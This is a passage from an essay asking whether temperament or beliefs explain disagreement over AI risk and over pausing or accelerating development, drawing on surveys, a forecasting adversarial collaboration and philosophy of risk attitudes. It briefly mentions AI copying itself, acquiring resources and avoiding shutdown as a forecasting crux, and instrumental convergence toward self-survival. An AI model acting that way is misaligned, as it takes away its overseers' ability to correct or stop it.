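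Such an analysis would be worth doing but probably wouldn't settle the question. A sample of 125 people gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25, and most links between personality and opinions about AI in the general public are smaller than that. The survey measured each belief with a single statement and each trait with several, which would favor the traits. AE Studio's reports also don't mention a question about the probability of catastrophe, which is the belief most likely to matter.

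### Effective altruists in 2018

An earlier and larger survey found the opposite of AE Studio's result on neuroticism. In 2018, 1,602 people answered at least some of the personality questions in the EA Survey, a regular poll of effective altruists. The men scored lower on neuroticism than other men of the same age, by about 0.39 standard deviations at ages 21 to 30 and 0.37 at ages 31 to 40.

The 2018 comparison is more convincing because it matched people by age and sex, though its test had only two questions per trait. Differences in commitment don't seem to explain the conflict, because the roughly 250 people in the 2018 sample who volunteered more than five hours a week also scored lower on neuroticism than AE Studio's effective altruists. However, the surveys used different tests, took place in different years and recruited participants differently. Nobody appears to have shown that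 people who work on AI safety are more anxious by temperament than their peers.

Members could be low in neuroticism because anxious people are less likely to join or more likely to leave. Much work in the movement depends on short grants, which might put anxious people off or wear them out. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same members' personalities over several years and record who left.

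Respondents to the 2018 survey also rated how much priority the movement should give to different causes. Researchers compared the ratings for global poverty and mental health with those for AI risk, pandemics, nuclear security and other threats to humanity's survival. People who said they less often tried to see things from another person's point of view gave slightly more priority to the threats to survival. All the links between personality and priorities were small, and none concerned strategy, since someone who ranks AI risk first could favor either pausing AI development or having a careful lab continue it.

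### How selection can mislead

Small or surprising links between traits inside a community can result from who joins it. Suppose that, of 400 people, half are worriers and half give a high estimate of AI risk. The two traits are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 100 people. Anyone who is a worrier, gives a high estimate, or both joins an AI safety group, and the other 100 people stay away.

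| | High risk estimate | Low risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Worried** | 100 join | 100 join |
| **Calm** | 100 join | 100 stay away |

All 100 calm members of the group have a high estimate of AI risk, because calm people with a low estimate had no reason to join. Only half of the 200 worried members have a high estimate. The correlation between worry and a high estimate is zero among all 400 people but −0.5 among the 300 members. A researcher who surveyed only the group might conclude that worrying makes people think AI is safer.

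The same error can affect strategy preferences. Suppose that everyone with a high estimate of the risk supports a pause and everyone else opposes one, whatever their temperament. Among all 400 people, worriers and calm people support a pause equally often. Within the group, all of the calm members support it, but only half of the worriers do. A study of members that measured only traits would find that temperament predicted support for a pause, even though it had no influence. A study that also measured risk estimates would avoid this error, because members with the same estimate take the same position on a pause.

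This can happen even without a strict rule for who joins. If 10 percent of people with at least one characteristic join, and 1 percent of those with neither, the group has 31 members. Ten of the 11 calm members have a high estimate, compared with 10 of the 20 worriers. Surveying more members wouldn't remove the distortion, because it comes from the absence of people who didn't join.

If a group admits only people who both worry a lot and give high estimates of risk, a survey of its members can't reveal any link between the two. Milder selection of this kind could explain why the 2018 survey found such weak links between personality and priorities. It also limits what AE Studio's data can show about politics, since the sample has only four conservatives, too few to compare with other respondents.

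### Accelerationists

No published survey appears to have measured the personalities of accelerationists. AE Studio recruited its sample on forums where concern about AI risk is common, so that sample can't represent them. The closest evidence is the Rethink Priorities poll's data on people who oppose a pause, but those people don't necessarily want AI developed as fast as possible.

It's also hard to say who belongs to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began around 2022 as a loose online movement with a name that plays on effective altruism. Supporters often join just by adding "e/acc" to a social media profile, which may be under a pseudonym. Joining and leaving take almost no effort, and there is no admissions process, so selection by gatekeepers can hardly explain what members have in common. In alignment research, by contrast, most of AE Studio's respondents had funding, which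 means somebody had chosen them.

Manifestos and essays show which arguments accelerationists use, but they are a poor guide to temperament. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* expresses optimism about technology rather than optimism in general, and his firm invests in AI companies, so the position could also reflect a financial interest. Barnett's case for acceleration rests on the deaths that faster medicine could prevent, which could appeal as much to someone who fears illness as to someone who enjoys risk. wolajacy accepts a moderate risk of catastrophe and still wants to go ahead. These three writers reach similar conclusions for such different reasons that there is little reason to assume they share a personality.

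Press coverage is similarly limited because it mostly features founders and investors, who may not resemble their followers. A useful study would give the same questionnaire to followers of well-known accelerationists, followers of well-known pause advocates, and programmers who follow neither. It should ask about risk-taking, optimism, liberty, AI timelines, the chance of catastrophe and the benefits of faster progress. Even then, the sample would overrepresent people who like arguing online.

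### What Anthropic's staff expect

People may also join a community because of their beliefs rather than their temperament. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic staff and US adults what they expected from AI (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). A Korean-language account, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

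Staff expected faster AI progress than the US public did. Ninety-one percent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

All four processes could contribute to this gap. People who expect rapid progress have more reason to apply to an AI company, and the company has more reason to hire them. Those who come to doubt that progress may leave, and those who stay hear confident forecasts from colleagues every day. Staff may also know more, because they work with new models before the public does. On the tasks AI suits best, 59 percent of staff said it cut the time needed to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. Their jobs differ too, so the same tool may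 save a programmer more time than a nurse.

Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. This counts against a simple explanation from temperament, because if Anthropic's staff were simply more optimistic people, we would expect them to predict less unemployment than the public for the same amount of automation. The survey didn't measure personality, so this is only indirect evidence.

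To separate selection from socialization, Anthropic could ask new employees for their forecasts in their first week and again a year later, and ask the same questions of people who turned down an offer. If new employees already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and their answers barely changed, socialization would explain little of the gap.

The gap in forecasts also doesn't show which plan staff prefer. Many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work at companies whose staff probably share these expectations, yet they asked for the means to slow down. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on 2024 surveys, likewise found that experts and the public differed widely in their predictions and enthusiasm, but that both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short.

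## Differences in starting assumptions among experts

Differences in knowledge may partly explain why Anthropic's staff and the public expect different things from AI, but they explain less well why people who have studied the same arguments together disagree. In spring 2023, 22 forecasters and AI specialists spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the median estimate was 20 percent in one half of the group and 0.12 percent in the other.

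Experts may disagree about a particular case because they start with different assumptions about how the world usually changes and which arguments to trust. Researchers often call these assumptions a worldview too, but a cultural worldview is about who should have power and what people owe each other. Two egalitarians with the same opinion of companies and governments can disagree about whether big changes usually take decades. The theory of cultural cognition links values to beliefs about particular dangers, but it doesn't predict which of the two will trust a ten-step argument.

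*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many machine learning researchers implicitly assume "the default is everything going well" until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise. A researcher who assumes this can carry on as before even after finding no flaw in an argument for AI risk. The assumption resembles More's burden of proof, but it concerns what people believe rather than what they would allow.

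Starting assumptions don't fit neatly on either side of the strong claim. Evidence can count against them, as it can against any claim about the world, but a person may apply them to one subject after another for a lifetime. Someone might think the world changes slowly because they have read a lot of history, which is an ordinary belief, or because they are calm by nature, in which case their temperament affects their forecasts through the assumption.

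### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 project followed a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament's median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the institute rewarded persuasive arguments.

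Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again with fewer people and more time in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom the institute expected to give estimates above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them. Because the institute picked people for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the two groups cannot be generalized to experts as a whole.

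An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants debated on a private forum, and each had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60 to 30 percent, cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk as a reason. GPT-4 had just come out, so some of the small convergence came from the news rather than the discussions.

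Opponents in other fields don't reliably change their minds either. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 percent reported a shift in beliefs, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated". AI experts' failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that something unusual, such as temperament, explains their disagreement.

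### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

Misunderstanding probably explains little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side summarized the other's best arguments, and the summaries mostly matched what the other side had written. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out one notable point from the concerned group's list, that human survival would require many things to go right.

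To test the explanation about 2030, participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 1.2 points on average, or 5 percent. The gap would shrink to 19.2 points if testers didn't find these abilities, because the concerned person would worry less, but grow to 30.3 points if they did.

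A gap can widen like this even when both people respond to evidence in the same way. Suppose one person starts at 0.1 percent and another at 25 percent, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. The first should move to about 1 percent and the second to about 77 percent. To reach 25 percent, the first person would need evidence that is more than 300 times as likely. So when a gap remains after eight weeks of argument, we can't conclude that either side is ignoring evidence or that temperament is keeping the estimates from changing.

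The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later going above 1 percent, because the average of their possible future estimates must equal their current one. The researchers also asked about only one event at a time, so several surprising events together might have a much larger effect than the 5 percent suggests.

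Longer-run expectations explain more of the disagreement. Skeptics put the probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90 percent, and the concerned group put it at 88 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before widespread adoption.

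The groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median estimates were:

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

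The skeptics expected almost as much trouble as the concerned group, but later. They also gave a higher chance (4 percent versus 2 percent) that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100. These forecasts are evidence that the concerned group were not just gloomier people.

The remaining explanation is that the groups started from different assumptions about the world. Skeptics tended to assume that change is slow and that events rarely follow a theory. The concerned participants had in mind the many large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be dangerous by default. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something smarter than they are.

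Each side also thought that the other's prediction depended on an unlikely series of events. Suppose extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50 percent chance. Its probability is then about 3 percent. If survival instead requires five independent things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance, its probability is about 33 percent, which leaves a 67 percent chance of extinction. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and a person's answer depends mostly on which outcome they treat as the default.

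This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from the researchers' reading of participants' comments, because the study didn't measure starting assumptions separately from views on AI.

The collaboration also didn't ask which AI plan anyone favored, and a large gap in p(doom) may not produce a large gap in policy. One skeptic thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same response as a 25 percent chance. The median skeptic did put the chance of something that deadly by 2100 at 1 percent, compared with 32 percent for the median concerned participant. On the other hand, the groups had different expectations of a pause. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe was 9 percent if a six-month pause happened by 2030 and about 22 percent if it didn't, while the skeptics' median was about 0.1 percent either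 way. (Participants may have been thinking about what a pause would reveal about the world, as well as what it would achieve.)

### Long arguments, trusted peers and personality

Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while skeptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. This could reflect a lasting difference in how people think, and perhaps in personality, but readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the researchers had seen it only on the topic of AI. One reader suggested that it comes from the position each side has to defend. Someone who says AI won't cause extinction can point out that no technology ever has, while someone who says it will needs a longer argument to explain why the future will differ from the past.

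Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both groups long theoretical arguments about unrelated subjects. If the concerned participants also trusted those arguments more than the other group did, their trust would look like a general habit.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from their peers. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The group's median estimate was 6 percent if they did and 32 percent if they didn't. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds.

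This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. The experiments on cultural cognition also left it unclear whether people were protecting their place in a group or trusting different sources. Either way, whom people trust affects their p(doom), so forecasts that look independent may be partly borrowed from others.

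The Forecasting Research Institute raises the possibility that personality matters, though the study's participants did not take a personality test. It suggests that skeptics may be more conscientious, because they spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated a lot by email. Early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned participants were more open to experience.

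The evidence for conscientiousness is especially weak. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who earned that status through sustained effort in forecasting contests, so their diligence could reflect how the institute recruited them. Openness at least has a plausible mechanism, since open people might take strange arguments more seriously. But New Zealanders high in openness were slightly less supportive of strict AI regulation. If openness makes experts more worried about AI, it must either affect them differently from the public or raise worry without raising support for restrictions.

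### Unfamiliar arguments

Some experts may be unconcerned because they haven't come across the arguments for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional experience or advanced training in AI. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew less about it were more likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks.

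That correlation had a magnitude of 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variance. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had participants read one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology, and none of the four changed opinions much. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the project and hardly changed their views either.

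The survey did include something close to a strategy preference. Field asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible". Respondents who wanted it soon tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (an average of 3.4 on a five-point scale), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). Field sees two competing views of AI in these answers, as a tool that people can control and as an agent that they can't.

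An expert's belief about what AI is like was therefore a good predictor of how fast they wanted AI to be developed. This supports the view that beliefs shape strategy preferences, but the survey didn't measure personality traits, so it can't compare the two. People who want AI soon may also look for reasons to think it controllable. The sample is another problem, because only about 10 percent of the people Field invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that supported the survey.

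### Reasons given in public

Experts also explain their views at length in interviews, and those explanations are mostly about how the world works. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analyzed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026, in an updated version of a 2025 working paper. They used language models to break each argument into premises, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where they first conflicted. On existential risk, the conflicts fell into these types:

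| Type of premise | Share of underlying conflicts | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Current fact | 19% | 39% |
| Value judgment | 11% | 17% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

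Koçak and colleagues say that explanations based on cultural values wouldn't predict this pattern. That seems wrong, at least for cultural cognition, which predicts that people with different values will also disagree about causes and forecasts.

Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons people give may not be the ones that moved them. A podcast guest whose pessimism came from an anxious temperament would be unlikely to say so. They would offer a forecast, and might sincerely believe it was their whole reason. The researchers tried to recover values that speakers left unstated, but temperament isn't a premise in an argument, so even a perfect reconstruction of the argument would miss it.

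The topic probably matters too. Values have little direct bearing on predictions of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but they matter more in deciding what to do. Barnett's case for acceleration, for example, depends on how to weigh the deaths that faster medical progress could prevent. The same method might find many more conflicts over values if applied to arguments about pausing AI.

The podcast offers some support for the idea that people need longer arguments to defend concern about AI. Pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises, and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is small, but it comes from guests who were not involved in the adversarial collaboration.

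### How forecasts have changed since 2023

If temperament fixed people's expectations of AI, new evidence shouldn't change them much. There has been plenty of new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI reached that level in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters by more.

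The institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The rest was uncertainty within each expert's own forecast.

The panel has also answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, members predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

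| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as experts did, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. They now expect artificial general intelligence slightly earlier than experts do, with a median date of 2047 compared with 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The same people gave different answers nine months apart, so a stable trait alone can't explain the change. The change also counts against the idea that superforecasters are too cautious by nature to accept that AI will transform the world.

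But the changes were modest for most people. Among the experts and superforecasters, 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15 percent rose by more than a point and 11 percent fell by more than that. Some of this could easily be noise, from people who answered a hard question slightly differently without having changed their minds.

Temperament could still affect which experts give higher forecasts than others, because everyone's forecast can rise without changing their order. The institute could check this by giving panel members a personality test and seeing whether it predicts who gives higher forecasts in every round and who changes their forecast most when new evidence arrives.

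People can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to be dangerous. Superforecasters have come close to the experts on how much AI will change, but they remain more hopeful that the change will be good. In the 2026 round, 70 percent of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public.

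## Whether a preference is discredited by its origin in temperament

Suppose better studies found that anxious people favor a pause because they are anxious, and bold people favor acceleration because they are bold. Someone who recognized themselves in this finding might wonder whether to trust their own preference. The argument for trusting it less runs as follows:

1. A person's preference among AI plans is largely due to temperament.
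2. Temperament has no bearing on which plan is best.
3. A view deserves less confidence if its cause has no bearing on whether the view is correct.
4. So the person should be less confident in their preference.

Current evidence gives little support to the claim that temperament is largely responsible for people's preferences about AI strategy. Even if the weak link between personality and support for strict AI regulation in the New Zealand survey is entirely causal, moving someone from one standard deviation above average to one below on the most predictive combination of the six traits would change their support by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. That might change the mind of someone who was nearly undecided, but hardly anyone else's. Temperament could still matter much more for some people than for the average New Zealander in 2019, so it's worth asking what would follow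 if it did.

### When a belief's origin counts against it

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those whose truth depends on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

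In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses Cohen's case to ask when such a discovery should change a person's mind. It can't always do so, because upbringing and schooling influence almost everything we believe, and if every such influence discredited a belief, we would have to give up nearly all our beliefs. A cause can also supply good grounds. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. Similarly, anxiety may lead someone to start reading about AI accidents, and what they read may then be their reason for wanting a pause.

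Vavova imagines an experiment in which you watch a video and then read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data, but they can't tell you which half you were in. You couldn't reasonably reply that pet therapy obviously works, so you must have been in the unaffected half. If you were 90 percent sure that it works, and would have been 50 percent sure without the data, an even chance that your reading of the data was worthless should lower your confidence to about 70 percent.

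Somebody could have shown the experimenters hidden cues too, but they have no evidence of this, so they needn't doubt their own reading. Vavova argues that you should lose confidence to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken, not merely because you could be. That reason must be independent of the belief in question and the arguments for it. Requiring you to prove first that you are reliable would lead to general skepticism, because nobody can prove that they aren't deceived about everything.

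Suppose Rosa favors a pause in AI development and discovers that worry has led her to read twenty reports of AI failures and only two of safeguards that worked. She has evidence that her sample was lopsided, and she can correct it by reading more. Suppose instead that she learns only that her calm twin brother has read exactly what she has and wants development to continue, and that she would probably agree with him if she had his temperament. She has learned that she could have believed otherwise, but she hasn't found any particular mistake.

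Philosophers disagree about what Rosa should do then. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, thinks it depends on whether the influence made her break her own standards of reasoning. He gives the example of a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that the plane is very high. Lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's judgment without warning, so the pilot should doubt the calculation even if it is flawless. Rosa is in the same position if worry may be making her accept alarming reports that she would dismiss as badly sourced on any other subject.

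Elga also describes infant twins, Jack and Jill, whose parents toss a coin to decide which twin gets a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive and which gets one with the opposite effect. Jill grows up to believe in God and Jack doesn't. If Jill's reasoning fits her own standards perfectly, Elga thinks she may keep her belief and count herself lucky. If she had to give it up, no reasonable person could ever conclude that a coin toss had determined how they judge things. That is absurd, since Jill's parents could show her a video of the toss.

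Vavova is stricter. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a fact about the analytic/synthetic distinction, one of them was misleading its students, and Cohen had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Silva also argues, in *Etiological information and diminishing justification* (2018), that learning where a belief came from can by itself weaken its justification. Yarandi takes a middle position in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (2023), arguing that in some "gray cases" the discovery gives a person reason to look into the worry but not to give up the belief.

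Rosa's case is probably gray unless she has a view about which twin is the better judge of danger. If she thinks they are equally good judges, leaving AI aside, her brother's disagreement is evidence against her forecast.

### Disagreeing with an equal

Disagreement of this kind seems to explain only part of the worry about irrelevant influences, although Vavova reports that White traces all of it to disagreement. As Vavova points out, people brainwashed by a dictator would have reason to doubt their beliefs even if nobody disagreed with them. But disagreement does matter. Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that you should give the opinion of someone you count as an equally good judge the same weight as your own.

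Suppose you and such a friend judge a long series of horse races without hearing the official results. If you could be 70 percent confident in your own verdict each time you disagreed, you would end up almost certain that you were the better judge, only because you had assumed that your friend made most of the mistakes.

Elga's rule doesn't always require you to move toward the other person's view. If you calculate your share of a modest restaurant bill as $28 and your friend says $280, you may trust your own figure, because you would have said beforehand that whoever gave an absurd answer was probably wrong. People also rarely think that those they disagree with most deeply are equally good judges. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about whether humans have souls and how much rights matter in ethics, so Ann already thinks Beth is a poor judge of such questions.

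The adversarial collaboration on AI risk only partly resembles Ann and Beth's dispute. Each side did expect to learn most from its own peers, but the two sides expected similar AI capabilities by 2100 and mostly understood each other's arguments. That much agreement makes it harder for either side to dismiss the other as poor judges, so by Elga's rule many participants probably should have moved further than they did.

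### Caution and boldness as parts of a rational choice

A preference for one AI strategy over another depends on both a forecast and a judgment about how much risk is worth taking. Temperament plausibly has no bearing on whether the forecast is right, because being anxious doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. But a cautious person and a bold one may both be entitled to their answers about how much risk to take.

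*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives a medical example. One treatment will certainly shorten your life by two years. Another has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The second treatment has a smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but it doesn't seem irrational to choose the first to avoid the risk of losing 18, even if you value every year equally.

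*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) sets out a theory that permits both choices. Standard decision theory values a gamble using the utility (value) and probability of each outcome. Buchak adds a risk function, r, which measures how much weight a person gives to benefits they have only some chance of getting. A gamble's value is then the utility of its worst outcome plus the gains in utility from each outcome to the next better one, with each gain multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.

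Buchak's main example is a choice between a dull job worth 4 and a start-up worth 1 if it fails. The start-up has an 80 percent chance of paying at least 3 more than that, a 30 percent chance of another 2, and a 1 percent chance of another 1. If r(p) = p, the start-up is worth its ordinary expected utility, 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, so you should narrowly prefer it. A cautious person with r(p) = p² would value it at 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10 and keep the job.

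We can apply the same functions to the earlier example, in which a pause is worth 70 for certain, and continued development is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. This time, everyone agrees that the chance of catastrophe is exactly 20 percent.

| Attitude to risk | Value of the start-up (the job is worth 4) | Value of continuing (a pause is worth 70) | Favors a pause if the chance of catastrophe is above |
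|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, r(p) = p² | 3.10 | 64 | 16% |
| Neutral, r(p) = p | 4.01 | 80 | 30% |
| Bold, r(p) = √p | 4.88 | 89 | 51% |

The cautious person wants a pause and the other two want to continue, though all three agree on the probability and value of every outcome. If all three attitudes to risk are rational, there is no single best plan that temperament could lead them away from. A cautious person who learns that caution explains their preference therefore has no reason to be embarrassed by it.

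Buchak doesn't think every attitude to risk is reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but gives far too much weight to the worst case. Other theorists hold that only risk neutrality is rational. A common argument for neutrality is that it does best over a long series of gambles, but this argument is weak for a gamble that humanity might take only once.

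Buchak's theory can defend only temperament's direct effect on preferences, not its effect through beliefs. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but worry leads the cautious person in the table to say 20 percent. They now want a pause, though at 10 percent they would have wanted to continue. They have counted their caution twice, in the forecast and in the choice, and it is legitimate only in the choice. A bold person makes the same mistake if enthusiasm lowers their forecast.

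### Choosing risks for other people

An attitude to risk that is reasonable for your own career may be wrong to impose on eight billion people. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* distinguishes three views of how to choose for someone else. On the first, you may use any rational attitude to risk, including your own. On the second, morality requires one particular attitude of everyone who chooses for others. On the third, you should defer to the attitude of the person affected.

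Buchak thinks that when you choose for someone else, you should defer to their attitude to risk if you know it. If you don't, you should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, so that nobody could fault you for taking too great a risk. Suppose an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly help a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would do little good or harm either way. You might gamble on heat for yourself, but on Buchak's view you should choose ice for the acquaintance unless you know that they would take the gamble. Buchak (2026) has since proposed a general schema for risky choices on behalf of others, whether or not you know their attitudes.

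This could greatly affect AI policy. Suppose everyone accepts the 20 percent figure, but 60 percent are neutral or bold and 40 percent are cautious. A majority vote would favor continuing, whereas Buchak's default would favor a pause, because a majority's willingness to take a risk isn't enough to justify it when a sizeable minority would reasonably refuse.

Other philosophers dispute Buchak's approach to groups, which asks what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that it sometimes recommends options that every rational person affected would reject, and options guaranteed to distribute well-being worse. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the assumption of equal chances. Deferring to everyone's own attitude to risk also has problems, because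 according to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, several proofs show that respecting unanimous preferences based on those attitudes can conflict with choosing a gamble that is sure to turn out better.

The cautious default is also much less helpful when no option is safe. Ice can't do the acquaintance much harm, but a long pause could deprive many sick people of treatments that might have saved them, and they could fault whoever imposed it. Some philosophers have argued that caution on behalf of future generations makes preventing human extinction less desirable, because humanity's future might be terrible if it survives. Mogensen objects that respecting other people's attitudes to risk doesn't require such caution.

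Even so, anyone who rejects the permissive view must accept that a lab's chief executive can't justify gambling with everyone's lives by citing their own boldness, and a legislator can't justify a ban merely by citing their own caution.

### Ambiguity aversion and free information

Buchak defends caution when the odds are known. Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, needs a separate defense, because critics such as Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that it leads people to make inconsistent choices or turn down free information.

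A version of one of Ellsberg's urns shows the problem. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball and can bet $90 will be yours if it is black or yellow, or if it is red or yellow. The chance of black or yellow is exactly two in three, which makes the first bet worth $60. The chance of red or yellow could be as low as one in three, which would make the second worth only $30. If you follow the maxmin rule, which compares bets by their worst case, you bet on black or yellow.

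Someone now offers to tell you whether the ball is yellow, and to let you change your bet. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the ball must be red or black. There may be no black balls, whereas red still has at least a one in three chance, so you switch to the bet on red or yellow. Either way, you win exactly what you would have won by making that bet from the start. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay almost $30 to avoid being told. Similarly, an ambiguity-averse official might refuse a free safety test on a new model, because the result could lead them to switch to a plan that they now consider worse.

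Defenders reply that you can decide in advance to stick with black or yellow, in which case the information does no harm. But if you then learn that the ball isn't yellow, you have to keep a bet that now looks worse to you than the alternative. Defenders can add that critics ask people to act on an exact probability when the evidence doesn't support one. Cautious people who follow Buchak's theory can also end up refusing free information, so the objection isn't specific to ambiguity.

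The objection has some force because AI policy will involve a series of decisions as new evidence arrives, but it doesn't show that ambiguity aversion is always irrational. Someone who wants a pause because the odds are unknown should still be able to say in advance which findings would change their mind, and be willing to look for them.

### Why the argument favors no plan

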